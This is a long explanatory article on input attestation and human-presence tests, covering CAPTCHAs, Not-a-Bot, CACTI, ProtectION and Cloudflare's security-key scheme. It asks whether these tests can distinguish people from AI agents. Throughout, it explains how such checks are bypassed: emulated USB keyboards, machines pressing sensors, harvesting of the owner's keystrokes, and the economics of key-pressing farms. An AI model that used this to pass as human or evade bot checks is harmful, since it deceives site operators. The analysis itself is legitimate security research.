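# Input attestation and human-presence tests: can they tell a person from an AI agent using a real keyboard, mouse or screen?

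## What would it take to prove that a person made an input?

Input attestation means sending a keystroke, click or touch together with signed evidence about the hardware it came from. A human-presence test is any check meant to show that a person is taking part at that moment. The best-known example is the puzzle of distorted letters on a sign-up form. Websites, banks and ticket sellers use such checks because programs can easily produce input in bulk, and free email accounts and advertisements priced by the click are not worth offering if programs can open accounts or click without limit.

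For most of the web's history, automating tasks on a website required a script written for that site. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that reads a screen and operates a computer or phone to carry out a task, can find and press a button on an unfamiliar page without such a script. Automated requests already outnumber human ones on the network of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) puts them at 57.4% of requests for web pages in the week to 5 June 2026, a figure that includes all automated programs, not just AI agents.

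Proving that a device is genuine does not prove that a person used it. Much of the confusion about these systems comes from treating the two as the same. Tracing the path of a single keystroke helps to distinguish them.

### One keystroke, from finger to website

Suppose someone filling in a web form presses the A key on a USB keyboard, closing a switch. The keyboard's firmware, a program running on a small processor inside it, repeatedly scans the switches and detects that this one is closed. *How Keys Are Registered, and Interpreted by Computers*, a guide from the open-source keyboard firmware project QMK, explains that the firmware then sends a number for the key, in this case 4, rather than a letter.

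The number travels in a short message called a report, whose format comes from the standard for human interface devices (HIDs), such as keyboards and mice. The current version is the *Device Class Definition for Human Interface Devices (HID)* (2001), which USB-IF, the USB industry body, still links to from its page *Human Interface Devices (HID) Specifications and Tools*. In the standard's sample keyboard, a report is eight bytes long: one byte for modifier keys such as Shift, one spare, and six for the numbers of any other keys that are down. Pressing A puts a 4 in one of the six places, and releasing it puts a zero back. The computer collects reports at a fixed interval, ten milliseconds in the sample, and compares each report with the one before to work out what has changed. If two keys first appear in the same report, the order in which they were pressed is lost.

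When the keyboard is first plugged in, it also sends the computer its vendor number, its product number and a description of the kind of data to expect. The computer accepts this description without checking it. The report format has no place for a signature, and self-description was one of the standard's design goals, since it lets almost any keyboard work with almost any computer. The standard's "human interface device" class also includes devices that "may not require human interaction", such as bar-code readers and thermometers. The class name therefore identifies a data format, and recognising such a device gives the computer no information about who or what is operating it.

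The operating system then applies the keyboard layout. Number 4 becomes "a" under an American layout and "q" under a French one. The result goes to the program in use, here the browser, which turns it into events that the web page can read. W3C's *UI Events* (2026), a draft web standard, gives the order: a keydown event, two events for the change to the text, and a keyup event on release. A keyboard event includes the character, the key's position on the board, the state of modifier keys, whether the key is repeating because it is held down, and a time, which the browser adds.

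The website gets little more than the character "a", the key position it came from, and the times when the key went down and came up. The event has no field for the keyboard's maker or serial number and does not include the original report. It also doesn't prove that a physical key exists, because on-screen keyboards are expected to produce the normal events "even though they do not possess physical keys".

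Every browser event has an isTrusted property, but it can't prove that a person made the input. Buchanan (2015), in *Intent to Implement and Ship*, the notice that proposed the property for the Chromium browser, described it as true when a user action generated the event and false when a script did. His example was a password-protection extension that needed to tell the user's typing from events made up by the page. nodejs.cn's *Event*, a copy of Mozilla's developer reference, gives a more precise definition. The value is true when the browser, rather than the page's own script, generated the event, which includes events caused by some program calls. The browser's event looks the same whatever led the operating system to report a key press.

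An agent can join this path at three places:

- **Browser automation:** software operates the page through the browser's programming interface, such as the "remote control interface" that W3C's *WebDriver* (2018) standardises, and no physical input device takes part.
- **Operating-system software:** a program hands the system a key press or click as if a device had reported it, which is also how many dictation and remote-desktop tools work.
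- **Physical or emulated hardware:** either a machine presses a real key, or a device describes itself as a keyboard and sends the reports that a keyboard would send.

The nearer to the finger an agent joins, the less of the path remains in which its input could look different from a person's.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation is signed evidence, sent over a network, about the state or origin of a device or its software. A keyboard event alone carries no such evidence. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (Internet Engineering Task Force, 2023), describes the general model, in which an attester (the device) produces evidence, a verifier checks it, and a relying party, such as a website, acts on the result. One organisation may well be both verifier and relying party.

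The method rests on digital signatures. A device has a pair of keys: a private key that makes signatures, and a public key that lets anyone check them without being able to make new ones. A typical exchange runs like this:

1. In the factory, the maker places a private key in the device's trusted hardware, a chip or protected processor area that holds keys and runs code the main operating system cannot alter. The maker also signs a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate amounts to the maker's word that the private key exists only inside its hardware.
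2. Later, when a website wants evidence, the verifier sends a fresh challenge *n*, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
3. The device assembles its claims *c*, for example its model and firmware version, and returns them with a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *c* and *n* together).
4. The verifier uses the public key to check *s*, uses the maker's own public key to check the certificate, and confirms that *n* is the number it sent. It then compares *c* with its policy, which might be a list of acceptable firmware versions.

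Without the certificate, anyone could generate a key pair on a laptop and claim that the laptop is a keyboard, and without the challenge, an eavesdropper could record a valid answer and reuse it later. The challenge shows only that the device signed after the challenge went out, and the claims it signed may be older. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device can generate values long before it signs them, and they leave it to the signer to make sure that the values still hold. If the claim is "someone touched the sensor", a device could sign it in response to a new challenge long after the touch, and the answer would pass the four steps above unless the device's design rules this out.

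The certificate also supports only statements about a make of device, and a verifier may reasonably treat all devices of that make alike. Birkholz and colleagues warn against doing so when the decision depends on which device it is or who is using it. Their example is a company that wants to allow its own laptops on its network, but not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

They also observe that in many cases, such as phones and login keys, the owner or user of a device must not be able to extract its keys. Anyone who had the key could sign any claim without using the device. This matters for proving human input because the person who sets an agent to work on a device is very often its owner.

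The contents of *c* determine what the exchange establishes. If the claims concern firmware, a valid signature is evidence about firmware. For attestation to be evidence about a person, the device must sense something about that person and include it in *c*, and the verifier must decide to trust the maker's account of how the sensing works.

### What a CAPTCHA assumes

A CAPTCHA tests whoever is answering, not the hardware. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Rijo traces the technique to 1997, when the search engine AltaVista added distorted text to its form for submitting web addresses. A group at Carnegie Mellon University introduced the name in 2000. The group defined a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests which most people pass and current computer programs fail. The program can therefore grade answers to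 a puzzle that it could not solve itself, because generating a word and distorting it is much easier than reading the distorted word.

A CAPTCHA works by elimination: if an answer is correct and no program could have given it, a person must have. The argument depends on what programs can't do, and the definition of a CAPTCHA covers only "current" programs. The inventors knew this. They modelled the idea on cryptography, which also relies on problems that nobody has yet solved efficiently, and pointed out that whoever broke a CAPTCHA would have advanced artificial intelligence. In an interview for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CAPTCHA* (2012), Luis von Ahn, one of the inventors, said that people would probably stay ahead of programs for another ten years, but he was certain that the lead would end at some point. Ten years later, Whalen, Meunier and colleagues wrote in *Let The Right One In*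 (2022) that machine learning had already broken the link between solving a puzzle and being a person.

Rijo instead describes the premise as economic: the task should be cheap for a person and expensive for software. This is a weaker assumption, and it can hold even when some programs pass the test. A puzzle that some programs can solve still deters people from registering a million accounts if each solution costs more than an account is worth. But a test defended on these grounds only makes it more expensive to pose as many visitors, and doesn't prove that any single visitor is a person.

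Many CAPTCHAs today show no puzzle. A script in the page collects signals such as the pointer's path, typing rhythm and browser characteristics, and the CAPTCHA service issues a short-lived token. The website's server sends the token back to the service and, in Google's version, receives a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means the user is probably a person. Judging users by their movement and timing is called behavioural detection. It produces an estimate, and the website sets the minimum score it will accept.

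### Six claims behind one click

A website that has run one of these checks will usually record the result as "human", which could mean any of several things. Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2009), in *Not-a-Bot (NAB)*, a design for certifying requests that closely follow keyboard or mouse activity, separated two of them. Their software had to guess whether a human was operating the computer, and also whether she really meant to send the particular email in question. A fuller list has six claims:

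1. The device is genuine.
2. The input passed through the device and reached the website unaltered.
3. Something physically acted on the device.
4. A living person acted.
5. A particular person acted, or a person whom the website has not already counted.
6. That person meant this action, or wrote these words.

If a mouse had a signing chip, a ticket shop could require every order to come with a signed click on the "buy" button.

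Proving that a mouse is genuine does not prove that a click came from it. If the signature covers only the model number and the shop's challenge, a program can obtain a valid signature from the mouse and attach it to a click that the program produced in the browser. Signing the mouse's own reports would be better, but in the HID standard's basic format these contain only the state of the buttons and how far the mouse has moved since the last report, not what was under the pointer. The operating system and browser determine that a button press was a click on "buy", so some protected component there has to attest to that step. Otherwise, a signed press meant for one on-screen button can be applied to another.

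Even if the shop solves this problem and receives the signed report of a press exactly as the mouse sent it, there may have been no press. The mouse's electronics detect a closed circuit, and an electrical signal can close it without anything touching the button.

A motor can also press the button. Whalen and colleagues, who proposed replacing CAPTCHAs with a signed touch or look, acknowledge that an automated physical device can operate touch devices, but they regard biometric sensors as resilient to this attack. The WebAuthn login standard makes a similar distinction, with one signed statement for physical activation (user presence) and another for a local fingerprint, face or PIN check (user verification).

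Even if a living finger pressed the button, the shop still does not know whose it was. It may belong to a worker paid to click all day, or to one buyer using twenty mice to get twenty times the permitted number of tickets. Gummadi and colleagues describe the same problem with CAPTCHAs. Spammers passed the puzzles on to visitors of other websites, who solved them in exchange for free content, so the solvers were human but were not the users the CAPTCHA was meant to check. The mouse's certificate would not help much here, by design. A certificate unique to one device would let websites track its owner, so one login-key standard that Whalen and colleagues cite requires at least 100,000 devices to share each certificate.

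Finally, the right customer may press the button herself without meaning to buy. The page may have shifted under her pointer. She may have thought she was agreeing to something else, or an agent may have filled the basket and brought her to a confirmation she clicked through without reading. Gummadi and colleagues decided against asking users to confirm each email, partly because people who see many prompts get into the habit of clicking "OK".

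Meeting a higher-level claim does not guarantee the lower-level ones. A customer with an old unsigned mouse can click "buy" and mean it, but the shop will have no evidence that her device is genuine. Someone who cannot use a mouse may order by voice, so that a living person acts without touching a button. A customer may also tell her agent to buy two tickets at up to a certain price, then go out for the evening. No person is present when the agent clicks, but the purchase is what she intended. Whether the shop should refuse that order depends on which of the six claims it needs.

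## How does attestation of input hardware work, and whom does it trust?

The ticket shop's signing mouse would need new hardware, but Not-a-Bot, which Gummadi and colleagues published in 2009, works with ordinary keyboards and mice. A small program on the computer, called the attester, monitors the ports they plug into and does the signing.

The design responded to botnets, networks of PCs that criminals control remotely through malware. By one count from the time, the six largest botnets sent more than 85% of all spam. Hijacked PCs also overload websites with requests and click on advertisements to earn money for whoever displays them. Blocking such a PC stops the abuse but also cuts off its owner, who is usually still using it. Gummadi and colleagues wanted servers to distinguish the owner's requests from the malware's without requiring extra effort from the owner.

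### How Not-a-Bot signs a request

Malware may control the operating system, so the attester can't rely on the system's reports of key presses. It needs a trusted path: a protected route from an input device to the program that relies on it, which other software cannot read or change. Not-a-Bot builds and uses one like this:

1. As the PC starts, its Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, stores a hash of the attester's code. A hash is a short number computed from data, and any change to the data changes it. The TPM releases the attester's private signing key only if the hash is the expected one, so an altered attester can't sign.
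2. The attester runs beneath the operating system and listens at the keyboard and mouse ports. A key press that some program makes up inside the operating system never reaches those ports.
3. When the user sends an email or clicks a link, the email program or browser gives the attester a hash *d* of the whole request. For an email, this covers the text, the attachments and the addresses.
4. The attester looks up how long ago it last saw mouse activity (*δm*) and keyboard activity (*δk*). If the most recent activity is older than a set limit, it refuses. For web requests the limit is one second.
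5. Otherwise it adds a fresh number *n* and returns the signature *σ* = Sign(private key; *d*, *n*, *δm*, *δk*), with a certificate that traces the key back to the TPM. For web requests it leaves out the two times, which could help websites to track people.
6. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, computes the hash again from the request it received, and compares any times with its own limit. It also keeps a list of the numbers it has seen, for ten minutes in the case of web requests and a month for email, so that nobody can use an attestation twice.

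The verifier then applies a policy. An email provider can set its spam filter to be very strict and still let through suspicious-looking messages that carry an attestation. An overloaded website serves attested requests first but doesn't drop the rest, because some legitimate requests are automatic, such as a news page refreshing itself. An advertising company can ignore clicks without an attestation.

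Because the signature covers the email's content, nobody can move it to a different email, whereas a solved CAPTCHA has no connection to the messages later sent from the account. But the attester never compares the email with the keys the user pressed, so malware can wait until the owner types anything, in any window, and submit its own email within the time limit. Gummadi and colleagues call this harvesting. They considered having the attester search recent keystrokes for the text of the message, but gave this up as too complex because people switch windows, delete and overwrite. In a preprint of the paper, they describe the guarantee as one-sided, in that every request from a human gets an attestation but a bot can get one too.

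Not-a-Bot can also issue attestations when nobody is at the keyboard. A user who runs a script that sends email can approve a number of attestations in advance, and the attester releases them later when the script requests them. Gummadi and colleagues concede that malware could steal these by posing as the script. Even if none are stolen, these attestations show only that someone authorised a program beforehand, which is much like handing a task to an AI agent.

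### What the rate limit achieves

Harvesting works only while the owner is active, and the attester also enforces a minimum gap, *Δ*, between attestations. Gummadi and colleagues found that one second works well for email. If the keyboard or mouse is active for *T* seconds in a day, the PC can produce at most

*N* = *T* / *Δ*

attestations. Four hours of uninterrupted activity is 4 × 3,600 = 14,400 seconds, which allows at most 14,400 attestations a day. Nonstop activity allows 86,400.

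These ceilings are high. Spam bots of the time sent several tens of thousands of messages in a few hours. A botnet of 100,000 PCs, roughly the median size according to the paper, could still send up to 1.44 billion attested emails a day if every owner were active for four hours. Most of the scheme's benefit comes from the times when people pause, read or leave their desks.

The limit also applies per PC, not per person. A server can't even count requests by PC, because the attesters use group signatures, which let anyone confirm that one of several million machines signed a request but don't reveal which one. An AI agent that needs ten seconds for each action would make at most 8,640 actions a day, a tenth of what the limit allows.

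Gummadi and colleagues evaluated the design by simulation, using second-by-second records of keyboard and mouse activity from 328 volunteers at Intel, collected over a month in early 2007. They overlaid malicious traffic on each volunteer's record. The spam and click fraud came from malware they had caught on decoy computers. They simulated floods of web requests with records of sudden surges of ordinary visitors, which look the same to an overloaded server. Their worst case was a bot that holds back its requests until the owner touches the keyboard or mouse.

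Against this bot, Not-a-Bot cut the amount of spam that got past the filter by more than 92%, with no loss of legitimate email. It gave low priority to more than 89% of the bot's web requests and to none of the human ones. It detected click fraud with more than 87% accuracy and rejected no human clicks. The email result relies on combining attestations with a much stricter spam filter, which avoids blocking legitimate email only if the senders have an attester.

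All these percentages depend on the hours when the volunteers weren't typing. The simulation didn't include a device that types day and night, which would have no such hours.

### Whose side is the owner on?

Gummadi and colleagues assume in their threat model, the list of what an attacker can and can't do, that malware may control the operating system and every application. They also assume that the hardware works correctly and that software can't break into the TPM. The owner of a hijacked PC may be careless, but they assume she won't attack her own hardware. One of their two examples of such an attack is "building custom input hardware". They make no assumption about what spammers do with their own machines.

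This is reasonable for hijacked PCs, because the criminal is far away and controls only software. The person who could plug something into the computer is the victim, who has no reason to help him. A spammer could still buy PCs and fit them with custom hardware, but botnets are attractive because other people have paid for the machines.

When the owner runs an AI agent, the person with physical access to the PC is also the person who wants the agent's requests to pass as human. How Not-a-Bot would respond depends on where the agent's input enters the system. An agent that uses browser automation or operating-system software causes no activity at the ports, so on an unattended PC it gets no attestations, and Not-a-Bot works as intended. If the owner is typing in another window, the agent can use her keystrokes to get attestations, just as malware would. An agent that acts through a device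 that sends keyboard reports, or a machine that presses the keys, can create port activity whenever it needs to.

The resulting attestation would correctly state that the attester is genuine, the port was active within the last second and the content is unaltered. But an active port does not show that a person was present. The keyboard has no certificate, so the verifier has to trust it without proof.

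Other researchers disagree about whether hardware input is evidence of a person. In *CACTI*, Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that a programmable USB device posing as a mouse or keyboard can defeat any check of this kind. Shuang, Wong and Lie (2020), in *Using Context and Interactions to Verify User-Intended Network Requests*, wrote that only a physical human can perform hardware input events, which is false because such a device can produce them too. Trusting the keyboard may still be good enough for their system, which compares screenshots with hardware input to confirm that the user saw the correct page.

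The assumption also persists in work published after the botnet era. *Witnessd* (2026) describes a check that accepts a keystroke only if it appears both in the application's event stream and at device level within 50 milliseconds. The check screens out keystrokes injected by software, but keystrokes from an emulated USB keyboard would appear in both places.

### Protecting what the user types

Several related designs change the input hardware. Most protect an honest user from her own infected computer, so they can trust whoever is at the keyboard.

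*Safe Passage for Passwords and Other Sensitive Data*, by McCune, Perrig and Reiter, describes Bumpy, a system designed to keep passwords and card numbers away from malware. The keyboard encrypts every keystroke, and the user types two @ signs to mark what follows as sensitive. The operating system receives only encrypted data, which it passes to a small isolated program to decrypt. The browser receives asterisks in place of the sensitive text. When the user leaves the field, another isolated program, supplied by the website, encrypts the real text so that only the website can read it. A separate device, such as a phone, shows the user which website will receive it.

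The website can also get an attestation from the TPM that exactly these programs handled the input, which is evidence that malware did not read or alter the card number on the way. If an agent pressed the keys, Bumpy would protect its typing in the same way.

McCune and colleagues suggest that manufacturers might one day put a certificate in each encrypting keyboard, though they note that it is hard to prove a certificate belongs to a particular physical device. *Fidelius* (2018) explains why such a certificate would be useful. In its design for a trusted path between the keyboard, the display and a protected program behind the web page, the keyboard and the program must attest to each other, because an attacker can fake whichever side does not. Requiring certified keyboards would block home-made devices, but a machine could still press the keys of a certified keyboard.

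Jamshed, Go and Park address harvesting in *Suppressing Malicious Bot Traffic using an Accurate Human Attester*, which followed a 2010 workshop paper by Jamshed, Kim and Park, *Suppressing bot traffic with accurate human attestation*. They object that Not-a-Bot ties human activity too loosely to the message, so a bot can use the owner's activity to certify any content. In their design, the keyboard produces a short cryptographic code, or proof, for each key event. The email program stores the key events and their proofs while the user writes. When the user sends the message, an isolated attester has the keyboard confirm the proofs and checks that those key events produced the message. The TPM signs the message only after these checks succeed.

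Producing a signature takes 605 milliseconds in typical web browsing, of which the TPM's operations take 395. Checking the keystrokes for an email of 10,000 characters takes less than 30 milliseconds. This check stops a bot from attaching its spam to keystrokes that the owner made for something else. But if an agent types its own message on such a keyboard, the keystrokes match the message. Jamshed and colleagues promise that an attacker needs the valid attester and physical input devices to obtain a signature, which would hold even if no person were involved.

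### Protecting what the user sees

Signed keystrokes can still misrepresent what a user meant. *PROTECTION* (Dhar, Ulqinaku and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who types 100 into a form on an infected computer. The malware displays 10, so she assumes she missed a key and types another zero, and the computer now holds 1000. A system that signed each key press would accurately record 1000, an amount she never intended.

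One remedy is a separate confirmation device with its own small screen, on which the user approves each transaction. Dhar and colleagues reject it because people get used to confirming without looking, and because a small screen can show only simple content. Their design, ProtectION, puts a trusted device between the computer and its keyboard, mouse and monitor. The website signs a description of the form, and the page displays it as a QR code. The device finds the code in the video signal, checks the signature and draws the form over the code, where the computer can't change it. While the user fills in the form, the device withholds their keystrokes and clicks from the computer. It then signs the completed form and sends it to the computer as keyboard input. The computer passes the form on to the website, which accepts the protected fields only with that signature.

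ProtectION would be an obstacle to an agent that runs as software on the computer, because the computer can't click on the protected form or, in a mode that also keeps the data secret, read it. An agent that watches the monitor through a camera and works a keyboard plugged into the trusted device would face neither problem. Dhar and colleagues assume that everything plugged into the device is trustworthy, and they exclude malicious USB devices from the paper's scope.

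*A-Tag* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026), a more recent design, signs a file only after a phone's motion sensors detect the tiny movements of a living hand. Its threat model includes an attacker who physically handles the phone to influence the sensors, a case that Not-a-Bot set aside. The design still assumes that nobody can alter or bypass the program that checks the movements. That program runs on the owner's phone, and the paper describes only the hardware that holds the signing key as a strong root of trust.

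### CACTI proves a low rate instead

Nakatsuka and colleagues abandoned the goal of proving that a person is present. Like Rijo, they regard CAPTCHAs mainly as a way to make abuse more expensive. If a computer could prove it has acted only rarely, a website would get most of the benefit of a CAPTCHA without a puzzle.

In CACTI, the user's computer keeps a list of the times it performed some action, such as opening an account. The website sends a start time, a maximum count *k* and the current time *t*. Trusted hardware in the computer checks whether the list has no more than *k* entries since the start time. If so, it adds *t* to the list and signs a statement, called a rate-proof, that the user is within the limit. The website isn't told the actual count, and a group signature hides which computer signed. Someone who is over the limit, or has no suitable hardware, gets an ordinary CAPTCHA.

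Unlike Not-a-Bot, CACTI assumes the user may cheat. The list is stored on her disk, where she could delete entries or put back an old copy. To detect this, the trusted hardware keeps a hash that covers all the lists and a counter that can only go up. The design requires trust in the hardware's makers and in a provisioning authority, an organisation that checks each computer's hardware once and issues its signing key. Physical attacks on the hardware are out of scope. The keyboard doesn't matter, because the proof doesn't cover input.

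The cost of hardware still makes large farms of machines a poor investment. In 2020 the cheapest solving service charged $1.80 for a thousand of Google's CAPTCHAs, and a basic processor with the right trusted hardware cost about $70, enough to buy nearly 39,000 solved CAPTCHAs. If websites allowed each computer 20 actions a day in total, the processor would need more than five years to produce as many rate-proofs, and the rest of the computer would add to the cost. But someone who runs one agent on a computer she already owns pays nothing extra, and an agent that keeps to the limit gets the same proof as a person.

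### From prototype to product

These papers all describe prototypes, and none reports a deployment. Several of the prototypes use other equipment or software in place of a part that the design needs.

| Design | What it protects | What it takes on trust | What the researchers built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not-a-Bot | Servers, from bulk traffic sent by hijacked PCs | TPM, keyboard, mouse, the PC's owner | A working attester, with its benefits simulated from recorded activity |
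| Bumpy | Typed secrets, from malware | Encrypting keyboard and mouse, TPM, a separate display | A working system, with a small computer doing the encryption for an ordinary keyboard |
| Input-event proofs | The link between a message and the keys pressed | Modified keyboard and mouse, TPM | A working attester, with driver software imitating the modified devices |
| ProtectION | What the user sees and enters in a form | The added device, keyboard, mouse, monitor | A working device |
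| CACTI | Websites, from high volumes of actions | Trusted hardware, provisioning authority | A browser extension and protected program, without the hardware counter |

McCune and colleagues looked for keyboards or mice with programmable encryption and found none. CACTI as built lacks a counter, so a user could restore an old list and regain her allowance. The software kit Nakatsuka and colleagues used didn't support the counter, though they expect a finished product could easily include it.

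Dhar and colleagues suggest that a bank could issue ProtectION devices to its customers, who would have a reason to use them because the devices protect their money from malware on their computers. A ticket shop trying to keep out agents would be asking customers to install hardware for the shop's benefit, and customers who use agents would have a reason to connect them to the trusted device.

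## Does a touch on a security key prove that a person is present?

A security key is a small device, plugged into a USB port or tapped against a phone, that many people already use to log in. It contains a private key from its maker and normally requires a touch before it signs anything. In May 2021 Cloudflare began testing a replacement for CAPTCHAs, called Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood, that accepted a touch on a security key. Visitors who already owned one needed no new hardware. In *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs*, Meunier assumed that 4.6 billion internet users each meet a CAPTCHA every ten days and spend 32 seconds on it, which comes to roughly 500 years of human time a day.

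### From challenge to signature

The scheme borrows the procedure by which a website registers a new login key, but leaves out the account:

1. The visitor clicks a button marked "I am human", and Cloudflare's server sends a challenge. It includes the time and details of the visitor's browser and IP address, so that the answer soon expires and a different program can't use it.
2. The browser asks the visitor to connect a security key and touch it. It also asks permission to reveal the key's make and model.
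3. When the device senses a touch, it generates a new pair of keys, just as it would if the visitor were opening an account.
4. It signs the new public key and the challenge with its attestation key, the private key from its maker.
5. Cloudflare checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer.
6. Cloudflare discards the new public key and admits the visitor, provided that the rest of the request also looks human.

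An ordinary website would keep the new public key to recognise the customer at her next login, but Cloudflare has no account to attach it to and enters the same username for everybody. The attestation key doesn't identify her either, because each batch of at least 100,000 devices shares one, although Meunier concedes that some manufacturers use smaller batches.

As with Not-a-Bot's group signatures, this privacy means that Cloudflare can't count visits by device. A cookie could link two touches on one key, but Meunier ruled that out for privacy reasons, and a program could delete the cookie anyway.

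Despite the scheme's name, Meunier's own technical account describes a proof about a device, in which the visitor shows that she controls a public key signed by a trusted manufacturer. A few months later, Cloudflare's *Introducing Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Private Web Attestation with Cross/Multi-Vendor Hardware* (2021) described the desired information as a single bit, "that you own a hardware security key that is trustworthy". Because the proof covers only the device, any evidence about a person has to come from the touch.

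### What the two flags assert

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the current version of the login standard, specifies how a device reports a touch. Each response from the device contains a record of at least 37 bytes. Thirty-two bytes identify the website, four hold a counter that helps detect copied devices, and one holds yes-or-no flags, including one bit for user presence and another for user verification.

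The presence flag records that a user interacted with the device, typically by touching it. By definition, the presence test does not use fingerprint recognition or a PIN. W3C calls the user "present" once the test succeeds, but the device has only sensed a touch. In its definition, W3C assumes that a user did the touching, and the sensor cannot check this.

The verification flag records that the device made a local check, such as a fingerprint, face, password or PIN. The fingerprint never leaves the device. W3C says the aim is to distinguish individual users, but notes that several people may enrol their fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN. A website that sees two verified logins with the same credential can conclude that the same "user" made both, though that user may be more than one person. Cloudflare's scheme can't support even that conclusion, because it creates a new credential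 for every challenge and then discards it.

Neither flag means much without the maker's signature. The standard allows an authenticator, its term for the device that signs, to be entirely software on an ordinary computer, and that software could set both flags itself. Some registrations also skip both tests, for example when a website adds a login key for someone who has already agreed to it. A website therefore has to check both the flags and the signature.

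### What the 2022 study measured

Whalen and colleagues, most of them at Cloudflare, first tried the scheme on 17 of the company's employees. All of them completed both a test using a YubiKey, a common brand of security key, and a CAPTCHA that asks people to pick pictures from a grid. The key took 13.5 seconds on average and the CAPTCHA took 25. Fifteen employees preferred the key.

A later public demonstration also accepted the fingerprint and face sensors in phones and laptops. Over eight days, the researchers logged 1,896 sessions, of which 919 (48.5%) succeeded. Successful visitors took an average of 10.6 seconds from the first click, compared with 24.5 seconds for picture CAPTCHAs in Cloudflare's logs. The main obstacle was that some combinations of device, operating system and browser did not work. On a MacBook, for instance, the fingerprint sensor worked with Safari but not with Chrome.

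Of 93 survey respondents, 75% said they were likely to use the scheme when they had the hardware, and the same share preferred it to a CAPTCHA. Only 60% felt confident that it preserved their privacy. The respondents mostly came from a post on Cloudflare's blog and chose to give feedback, so they were probably keener on security hardware than the average ticket-shop customer.

All of these results concern usability. One of Whalen and colleagues' design goals was that the task should have "no solution without a human", but they never had a machine attempt it. To protect privacy, they logged only times and errors, so they could not tell from the log whether a machine had made any of the 919 successful touches. They note that either people or bots may also have solved the CAPTCHAs they used for comparison. One survey respondent wondered how well the scheme would resist "farms" of CAPTCHA-solving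 bots. The researchers left that question to future work and recommended a thorough security analysis before anyone deployed such attestations on a large scale.

### A machine can press the sensor

In the launch post, Meunier acknowledged that a drinking bird, a toy that tips forward to dip its beak, could pass the test if it managed to press the touch sensor. He argued that this would be slower than a professional CAPTCHA-solving service, because the bird could work no faster than the key produces signatures.

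That limits one key, but an attacker can buy more. Speed also matters little to somebody whose agent makes a handful of purchases a day. For bulk abuse, price is the better comparison, and Whalen and colleagues are less reassuring about it than the launch post. They put a solved Google CAPTCHA at $0.003 and a YubiKey at between $45 and $85, so a key costs the same as about 15,000 to 28,000 solved CAPTCHAs. If each challenge took 10.6 seconds, as it did for the study's visitors, one key working around the clock could pass about 8,150 a day and would pay for itself in two to four days. This leaves out the cost of the machine that presses the key and assumes that Cloudflare doesn't notice. Whalen and colleagues did not calculate a break-even point, but they acknowledge that automated pressing might be economically advantageous.

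CACTI's payback time was more than five years because of its rate limit. Cloudflare's scheme has no such limit, and adding one would be hard as long as the keys in a batch can't be told apart.

Whalen and colleagues suggest another way to make attacks expensive. Cloudflare sees which batches of keys people use around the world, information that attackers lack. If it finds a farm of machine-pressed keys, it can stop accepting that batch, and the attacker loses the money spent on them. A cautious attacker would have to buy many different models in realistic proportions. But blocking a batch also shuts out its honest owners, who may number 100,000 or more, so the measure works better against rare models than popular ones.

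It also conflicts with Cloudflare's plans for privacy. The company developed a zero-knowledge proof that lets a visitor show that her key is on an approved list without revealing anything else, including which key it is. Cloudflare could still remove a batch from the list, but it would no longer see which batch the suspicious visits came from.

Cloudflare's remaining reply is that the touch is only one signal, and its other checks for bots stay in place. This is a sensible way to run a website, but if a machine has pressed the key, the site has to rely entirely on those other checks to tell it from a person.

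People outside Cloudflare have since tested the scheme. In its help page, *Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood*, Cloudflare calls one such test well executed but says the scheme still makes an attack more expensive than CAPTCHAs do. The prices that Whalen and colleagues give suggest that an attack using a heavily used touch-only key is cheaper than one on CAPTCHAs.

### Does a fingerprint settle it?

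In August 2021 Cloudflare extended the trial to face and fingerprint sensors, as Biometric Update's *Cloudflare supports hardware biometric authenticators as CAPTCHA replacement* reported. Whalen and colleagues trusted these more than touch sensors because a machine can press a button, but they knew of none that had imitated a biometric. They also expected that an attacker would need expensive phones or laptops and would have to pay people for each check.

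The defence works only if the website rejects anything weaker. Cloudflare's help page still lists touch-only keys as supported, and an attacker will choose the easiest device on the list. Requiring the verification flag may not ensure a biometric check, because the flag also covers a PIN, which an agent that knows it can type on a keyboard. The website would have to accept only key models known to check a fingerprint or face.

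Another weakness is that people could be paid to touch a key, as they are paid to solve CAPTCHAs, provided the challenge can reach their device. When Whalen and colleagues wrote, it was still an open question whether people could forward hardware attestations in this way.

Suppose that a ticket shop accepts only fingerprints, that nobody can fake one, and that nobody forwards the challenge. When a customer touches the sensor, the shop has good evidence that the device accepted an enrolled finger shortly after the shop sent the challenge. Cloudflare's help page describes the device's message as "someone correctly entered a fingerprint on this trustworthy device".

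She then tells her agent to find and buy two seats. The agent works in the same browser, which the shop has already admitted, and nothing in the signed record shows that the agent has taken over. There was no attack and the sensor worked correctly, but the shop treated a fingerprint from one moment as evidence about the whole visit. One response is to monitor the entire session instead of relying on one check. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* describes a 2026 Cloudflare product, Precursor, that does this. The evidence then comes from the visitor's behaviour rather than the sensor.

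The shop could instead ask for a fingerprint at the moment of payment. This is better because it brings a person back for the most important step, but it doesn't show that the customer knows what she is agreeing to. W3C's definition of user consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, and a touch or fingerprint is only a common way to indicate that consent. The data the browser supplies for signing is mainly the type of request, the challenge and the website's address. The shop can link the challenge to a particular order on its own server, but that doesn't show the customer the order when she touches the sensor.

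People can touch a sensor in response to a prompt that misdescribes what they are doing, as hundreds did in Cloudflare's demonstration. The browser asked visitors to "verify your identity", the usual message for a login, although the scheme was designed not to identify anyone. Browser makers control that wording, and Cloudflare could not change it.

A fingerprint also puts no limit on how often one person can pass, which is the problem that one-per-person credentials try to solve.

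### CAHICHA brings the idea back

Four years after Cloudflare's launch, *CAHICHA* (Mitra, Sethuraman and Devi Priya V S, 2025) again proposed the presence flag as a replacement for CAPTCHAs. Its system uses a proxy, a server that receives every request before the website does. A new visitor must register a login key, much as in Cloudflare's scheme. The proxy requests both presence and verification, but the paper describes the server checking only the presence flag. The proxy then gives the browser a cookie that is valid for up to 24 hours.

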